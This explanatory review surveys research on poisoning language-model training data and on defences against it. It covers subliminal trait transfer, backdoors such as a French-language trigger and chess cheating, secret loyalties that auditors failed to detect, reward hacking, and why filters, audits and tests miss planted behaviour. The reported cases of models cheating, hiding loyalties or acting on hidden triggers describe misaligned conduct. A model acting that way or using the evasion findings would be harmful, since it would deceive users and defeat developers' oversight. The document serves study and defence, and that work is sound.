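In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from text unrelated to that trait. In the original example, researchers made a "teacher" model prefer owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers. The student then tended to prefer owls too. The preference transferred when both models came from the same base model, but not when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model.

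*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The trait corresponds to a direction in the teacher's activations, which slightly affects everything the teacher writes. Shifting a student's activations in that direction helps it predict the text, so training produces the shift, which also gives the student the trait. Such directions improved predictions most reliably on text from the model they came from, which would explain why the teacher and student need to be related.

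The text can also be ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher model that preferred a particular animal paraphrased passages without changing their meaning. Training on the paraphrases raised a student model's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference transferred even when the passages expressed dislike of the animal.

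A liking for owls is far from a harmful goal, so *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested more complex behaviour. One teacher answered in French if the prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on its number sequences, which contained no names and no French, answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and to none with a man's. Another teacher always tried to cheat in a chess game that it could win only by hacking. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, while the original model tried in 10.9%.

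These results are of limited use to an attacker because, in both experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which published text does not reveal. The researchers also transferred the French backdoor through text alone, but they used a different kind of teacher and 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) give a stronger reason for doubt in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it keeps a model's weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. In their experiments on open models, subliminal learning was strongest with a medium-sized addition and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. A Qwen student named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in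 50.4% of answers when it had the same system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) as in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt.

Pre-training adjusts all the weights, so if this result holds generally, web text is an unlikely channel for subliminal learning. Subliminal learning is more plausible when a company fine-tunes a model on text from a related model that someone has already corrupted.

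A planted response can also be missing from the training text because other text was designed to teach it. Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, in *Winter Soldier*, used an optimisation procedure to compute text that would teach a model a secret response to a secret prompt without containing either. This worked in models that they pre-trained from scratch, with less than 0.005% of the tokens poisoned. They intended the method to protect datasets, since an owner could use the secret to check whether someone had trained a model on their data. The experiment shows that searching the training text for a planted response may find nothing. It doesn't show that the same method could plant a goal, because the response was a fixed sequence.

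### What text about AI does without an attacker

Ordinary web text might influence an assistant's goals even if nobody has poisoned it. The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model that learns to write as an AI assistant may draw on them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They varied only the text about AI, then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios.

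The base model trained on unfiltered web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. When the researchers removed most of the text about AI, the rate was 31%. They also had other models write documents about AI systems in similar scenarios, and added enough of these to make up about 1% of the training text. Documents about misaligned systems raised the rate from 45% to 51%, while documents about well-behaved ones lowered it to 9%.

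They had written the documents to match the scenarios in these questions, so they also tested the models on questions without matching documents. On those questions, the documents about well-behaved systems lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, but those about misaligned systems had no effect.

Post-training reduced these differences but did not remove them. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved systems chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unfiltered text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned systems also ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. However, some models that received documents about misaligned systems only late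 in training remained more misaligned.

Text added late in training was generally very effective. After post-training, models trained on documents about well-behaved AI throughout base-model training chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time. The rate was 15.2% for models that received a tenth as many of these documents, all in the final 1% of base-model training.

The main result offers little evidence that such an attack would work. The extra documents about misaligned AI contained about 5.5 billion tokens, 13,000 times as much as 250 of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents, yet their effect was small and did not persist after post-training. The benefit of the good documents is more impressive, but the evidence comes from two-choice questions and one training run for each mix of text. A model that picks the better of two described actions might still act differently when it has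 tools and a long task.

### Preparing a model for later poisoning

In *secret loyalty*, an AI system covertly pursues the goals of a particular person or organisation. A conjecture from February 2026 is that poisoned pre-training data could make this loyalty easier to instil later. On this view, the pre-training poison alone is unlikely to produce it, because a model can know about loyal agents without being loyal. But planted text could teach the model who the beneficiary is, what they want and how a loyal agent would behave. An attacker who later gained access to the post-training data might then need fewer and less suspicious examples to make the assistant act that way.

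In the earlier calculation, three examples of flawed code made a reckless assistant as probable as a trustworthy one. If planted text had raised the starting odds of a reckless assistant from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, one example would have been enough.

Developers often build safety monitors by fine-tuning the same base model as the assistant, so one poisoning campaign might make both easier to corrupt. This is the most speculative part of the argument, since it depends on how much of the planted knowledge remains in the monitor and whether an attacker could use it.

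A result from Hu, Wright and colleagues supports the general idea. They trained some models on the documents about a cheating Claude and then on example answers, after which the models reasoned very little about reward. They then trained all their models in a simple setting that encouraged cheating. All the models cheated more, but those trained on the documents reasoned about reward substantially more often than the others. The documents had affected how the models responded to later training, even though the documents' immediate effect had almost disappeared.

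Tice and colleagues' main result suggests the opposite, since extra text about misaligned AI made the model easier to correct. Preparing a model this way may therefore help whoever trains it next, whether an attacker or a developer. A direct test would measure how many poisoned post-training examples it takes to create a secret loyalty, with and without the earlier documents.

According to *a research agenda for secret loyalties*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) used fine-tuning alone to give Qwen-2.5 models narrow secret loyalties, training them to favour a particular beneficiary under specific conditions. Auditors who had realistic access to the models but could not inspect their internals failed to tell them from normal ones. Direct questioning never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its general form.

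The agenda also describes a similar case that apparently arose by accident. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who made it. The example suggests that knowledge about a person can affect whose views a model consults, but deferring to an owner's opinions falls far short of covertly working for him.

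Nobody has publicly shown that text on the open web can plant a lasting, general goal in a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Two experiments come closest. Hu and colleagues planted behaviour through pre-training that survived post-training, but it was limited to a single command in models with at most 4 billion parameters. The Hitler experiment produced a broader character that appeared in response to a cue, but the researchers controlled the fine-tuning data, and someone who can only publish web pages would not. It is also unclear whether results from small models would hold for frontier models. Larger models were better at acting on descriptions in Berglund and colleagues' tests, which might make planting a goal easier, but in Graf and colleagues' experiments the larger models lost more of the planted preference after fine-tuning.

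## What can be done about poisoned training text

Developers can screen text before training, change what a model learns from it during training, and test or restrict the model afterwards. Many defences are meant for accidents, such as an assistant becoming hostile after training on careless medical advice. A deliberate attacker is harder to stop. Graf and colleagues assume that an attacker can use the publicly released filtering tools to check a text and rewrite it until it passes.

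### Checking sources and filtering text

Hu and colleagues recommend preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. File checks like those introduced after Carlini and colleagues' warning detect a picture that someone has swapped, but not a page that was malicious from the start. Developers also can't easily do without the open web, because Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3.

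A filter would have to catch nearly all the poisoned documents. If an attacker gets 2,500 of them into a collection and a filter removes 90%, 250 remain, and that many were enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor.

The usual filters are designed to remove low-quality text, not malicious text. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, 28.8% of pages with planted comments passed the general rules on length, symbols and repetition. Of those, 40.4% passed the language filter, and 47.1% of the pages that passed both steps also passed the quality filter, so 5.5% passed all three. Pages with their original comments passed at a similar rate, 7.2%, so the filters mostly removed pages for reasons unrelated to the poison. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed planted gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted claims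 survived.

Another kind of filter removes text with high perplexity, on the assumption that triggers look strange. This can work against triggers made of random strings. But *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) reports poisoned examples with lower average perplexity than the clean ones, so this kind of filter would tend to keep them.

Filters have the most trouble with text in which every sentence is harmless. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested 11 defences on fine-tuning data consisting of short answers to everyday requests. A model wrote the answers under instructions to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, and the researchers removed every answer that visibly did so. Models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour the target.

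The same filters caught every example of cruder poison in two tests, one on a backdoor marked by an odd word and the other, when they were told what to look for, on the Hitler experiment's data. On the new data, none of the main filters flagged more than 6% of the examples, about the same share as they wrongly flagged in clean data. One of these filters was a language model that had been given the target and an exact description of the attack. It did remove some answers with faint traces, such as one that included "bin liners", a British expression, in a list of things people forget for a party.

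Removing these examples hardly helped. GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favourite in 66% of answers after this filtering, compared with 64% when the researchers removed a tenth of the data at random. Having another model paraphrase every answer lowered the figure only to 44%. Draganov and colleagues then trained a classifier on real examples of the poison, which a defender would not normally have. It stopped only one of four attacks on a smaller model.

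These results are more worrying for a company that buys fine-tuning data than for one that collects web pages. In most of the experiments, all the examples were poisoned, and the effect depended on the poisoned share of the data, whereas in Souly and colleagues' work it depended on the number of poisoned examples. But the planted preference passed from a Gemma model to GPT-4.1, so this attack does not need two related models, unlike the original form of subliminal learning.

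### Scoring text by the character it encourages

A developer can also ask how an example would change the model, instead of how the example looks. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a screen based on directions for traits such as evil or sycophancy. Let x be a prompt, y the answer in the training data and y′ the answer the model would have given by itself. If a(x, y) is the model's average activation over an answer and v the trait's direction, scaled to length 1, the score is

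$$\Delta=\big(a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big)\cdot v$$

A high score for evil means the training answer lies further in the evil direction than the model's own answer, so training on it should shift the model in that direction.

Anthropic tested the screen on a million real conversations with language models. Training on the examples with the highest sycophancy scores made a model more sycophantic than training on random ones, and the lowest-scoring examples usually had the opposite effect. The pattern held even after another model removed the openly sycophantic examples. Some of the high-scoring examples looked harmless. Requests for romantic role-play scored high for sycophancy, and answers to vague questions encouraged the model to make things up.

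This is good evidence that the screen can find accidental causes of bad character. However, nobody in these tests was trying to evade it, and a developer has to name the trait first, so a search for evil might miss loyalty to a particular company. Four of the defences that Draganov and colleagues defeated also looked for patterns in numerical representations of the text. Those representations came from a separate general-purpose model and did not track any trait, so the defences' failure is weak evidence about whether persona vectors would have done better.

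### Whether to remove text about misaligned AI

Filtering can also target a subject. Tice and colleagues removed most text about AI from a base model's training data, and the model chose fewer misaligned actions as a result. Some alignment researchers think this kind of filtering would be a mistake, because a model that knew little about AI misalignment would be less useful for safety research and worse at advising governments about the risks.

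They also worry about how such a model would respond to later training. A model that has never read about reward hacking may try it less often. If it discovers reward hacking anyway, it will not know when people see it as an acceptable shortcut and when they see it as a betrayal. It might then draw worse conclusions about its own character, or be less able to correct itself. This is a conjecture, but it fits MacDiarmid and colleagues' finding that the way cheating was described to a model affected how far misalignment spread.

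The case for removal is weaker because adding examples of well-behaved AI had a larger effect in the same study. Removal also offers little protection against an attacker, who can write about a villain or a dishonest clerk without mentioning AI.

### Building good character into pre-training

A developer can label bad text instead of removing it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Tomek Korbak and colleagues automatically scored each sentence of the training text and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned from both kinds, and the researchers gave it the "good" marker when they wanted it to generate text. In models with 124 million weights, this reduced the average score for offensive language from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Using the markers throughout training also worked better than introducing them only in the last half or the last tenth.

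The model still produced offensive text when given the "bad" marker, though a developer could delete that marker before release. The method's protection against an attacker depends on its scorer, because poisoned text that scores well gets the "good" marker.

Minder and colleagues' *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* goes further by giving the model a particular voice to learn, that of a character who judges training documents by a written set of values. Starting early might help because, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues found, post-training mostly strengthened or weakened existing traits, and suppressed them mainly during preference training.

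Minder and colleagues used a classifier to find harmful documents, which made up 5.5% of the tokens, and added an equal amount of harmless text. A second model wrote a reflection of about 53 tokens for each of these 51.4 million documents. The harmful text stayed in the training set, so the model could still learn from it. Post-training then used 300,000 conversations in which the assistant spoke as the same character, a step the researchers call *persona binding*.

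The larger model, with 3 billion weights, chose the risky option in moral dilemmas 18 percentage points less often than an ordinary model. A model trained without the harmful documents showed no improvement. A smaller model, with 1.7 billion weights and a fifth as much training text, improved by only about 2 points, so the benefit may grow with scale. To check that the values came from pre-training, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited certain articles of the written values. The model still cited those articles 21% as often as before, while an ordinary model never did.

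Adding the reflections only near the end of pre-training protected against jailbreaks at least as well as adding them throughout. Resistance to jailbreaks was less durable than the advantage on values. After further training on 60,000 chemistry examples, the success rate of one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples brought it back to about 2%. The models with reflections throughout kept their advantage on values, although the chemistry training weakened it.

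The reflections added only 0.55% to the training text, but generating 51.4 million of them is expensive. At the larger scale, models trained on them near the end of pre-training also lost a little general ability. Minder and colleagues measured values by the probabilities the models gave to prepared choices, and did not test whether the character persists after reinforcement learning.

They did not plant poisoned documents either. In the mixture formula, a well-established good character lowers the starting odds of a harmful one, but a cue that appears almost only in planted documents could still overcome those low odds.

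### Inoculation during fine-tuning

Inoculation prompting, which MacDiarmid and colleagues used when they rewarded cheating, also works with fine-tuning examples. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put an instruction asking for the unwanted trait before each fine-tuning example, then removed the instruction when they tested the model. In one demonstration, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. After training with an instruction that said the model always speaks Spanish, the model answered in English, often in capitals, when tested.

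They then added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to datasets that cause emergent misalignment. This greatly reduced the misalignment, and the models still learned the narrow task, such as writing insecure code. It even worked on a dataset that had made a model misaligned merely by expressing odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

On the persona account, the instruction works like the security course, by giving the assistant another reason to write bad code. The training loss offers a related explanation. A network gives each token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. If z is the score of the correct token and p its probability, then

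$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z}=-(1-p)$$

If the instruction raises the probability of a malicious word from 0.02 to 0.9, the push to raise that word's score during training falls from 0.98 to 0.1. Training on that word is then likely to change the model less.

Tan and colleagues found support for this in the instructions that failed. One closely resembled a successful instruction but did not mention the flawed code, and it did not prevent misalignment. In another test, an instruction that relied on an invented association failed until they taught the model that association. The instruction therefore has to make the model expect the trait.

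They also tested the method against a deliberate backdoor, mixing 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with a special trigger, with 6,000 examples of secure code. The trigger became much less effective when they used an instruction that described the assistant as evil only when an unusual token was present. They could add this instruction to every example without knowing the trigger or which examples were poisoned. Instructions that did not mention a trigger helped much less. A developer therefore has to guess what kind of backdoor to expect, because "an unusual token" would not describe a trigger that was an ordinary phrase.

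Inoculation can also leave conditional misalignment behind. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' tests on the Hitler data, it reduced misaligned answers from 11% to 2%, but some prompts raised the rate to 13%. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring back the behaviour more strongly when they produce activations closer to those of the inoculation prompt. Similarity of activations predicted a prompt's effect better than similarity of wording, so it could help developers choose which prompts to test. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) examines a possible repair, in which developers restore the inoculation prompt and train the model to answer as it would without that prompt.

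Inoculation can use an invented word, which no user would type by chance, instead of an ordinary instruction. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 120 billion weights on 300 million tokens of documents about a special context, marked by a new token, in which AI systems may misbehave. They then fine-tuned it on risky advice within that context. Outside it, the model's average misalignment on other subjects was 17%, compared with 41% for a model trained without the documents. But ordinary inoculation did at least as well, and similar prompts still brought out the misbehaviour. The results also did not carry over reliably to models with 30 and 550 billion weights.

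### Steering a model towards the trait it should not learn

*Preventative steering* uses the same idea inside the network. During fine-tuning, the developer adds a persona vector v to the activations h at one layer, with a strength ε:

$$h'=h+\epsilon v$$

During training, the vector pushes the model toward the evil behavior in the data, so the weights don't have to change to produce that behavior. The developer removes the vector after training.

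Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) compared this with inoculation on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Shifting the Gradient*. To make the comparison fair, they chose strengths at which both methods interfered about equally with a harmless habit, writing in capital letters. The evil scores run from 0 to 100.

| Method | Evil score after moderately evil data | Evil score after very evil data | Capital letters learned |
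|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.3 | 91.7 | 99.4% |
| Preventative steering | 1.3 | 33.3 | 50.8% |
| Inoculation, three prompts in rotation | 2.0 | 31.6 | 54.8% |

Stronger versions of either method kept out nearly all the evil, but they also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals. This would matter to a developer whose data contain examples of useful skills as well as bad behaviour.

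The methods differed more when the model was already evil. Grant and colleagues continued to train such a model on very evil data. Its final score was 61 points lower with steering than without a defence, but only 0.7 points lower with inoculation. Inoculation worked better with a single fixed prompt than with three in rotation, but still much less well than steering. Steering may therefore be the better choice for a model that picked up a trait before the developer began fine-tuning. But the researchers had made the model evil by fine-tuning it, so it is unclear whether steering would work on a trait from pre-training.

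Their measurements partly explain the difference. Without a defence, training pushed the activations further in the evil direction. Inoculation almost eliminated this push, and steering reversed it. When the researchers cancelled this part of the training signal, steering protected the model less well but inoculation worked as before, so other effects must contribute.

Both methods require a developer to know which trait to guard against. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes a defence for unknown triggers. The developer plants a second backdoor so that the model comes to treat the new trigger and the attacker's alike, then trains away the shared response. This defence is aimed at an attacker, but it is applied during fine-tuning and would not stop poison from entering pre-training.

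### Testing and restricting the finished model

A poisoned model can pass a test that lacks its cue, as Souly and colleagues note. If a cue turns up by chance in one of every 100,000 test prompts, the probability that a test of 5,000 prompts includes it is

$$1-(1-0.00001)^{5000}\approx 4.9\%$$

For the backdoored agents, for example, the ordinary trigger was a file path that contained a particular company's name. Such a path would be common on that company's computers but might never occur in an outside test.

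Draganov and colleagues audited the finished models for planted preferences. Asking direct questions revealed something odd in every evaluation of a model that always favoured its target, but also gave a false alarm in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. This worked much less well when the preference depended on a cue. A more elaborate automated audit hardly separated poisoned models from clean ones in either case.

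*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) surveys techniques that try to reconstruct the cue that triggers a backdoor, check whether an answer stays the same when the input changes, or remove parts of a network that are inactive on clean inputs. Several were developed for classifiers, where a backdoor has to produce one of a few possible labels. The search is harder in a language model because it has far more possible responses. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that defences applied after training need access to the model's internals and a small set of clean data. Developers have both, but most customers don't.

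Monitoring a model in use avoids part of this problem, because the backdoor does harm only when the cue is present. Anthropic found that the evil vector becomes active before the model writes an evil answer, so a monitor might stop the answer if it is watching for the right trait. Steering against a trait's vector after training can also suppress the trait, but in Anthropic's tests this made the models less capable.

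Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they run. Their backdoor could do damage only by executing a command, whatever the trigger was. A developer can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it few permissions, allow only approved commands or ask a person to confirm risky ones. These measures require no knowledge of the poison, but they work best when the harmful action is easy to recognise. They would do much less against an agent that hid a different small flaw in each program it wrote.
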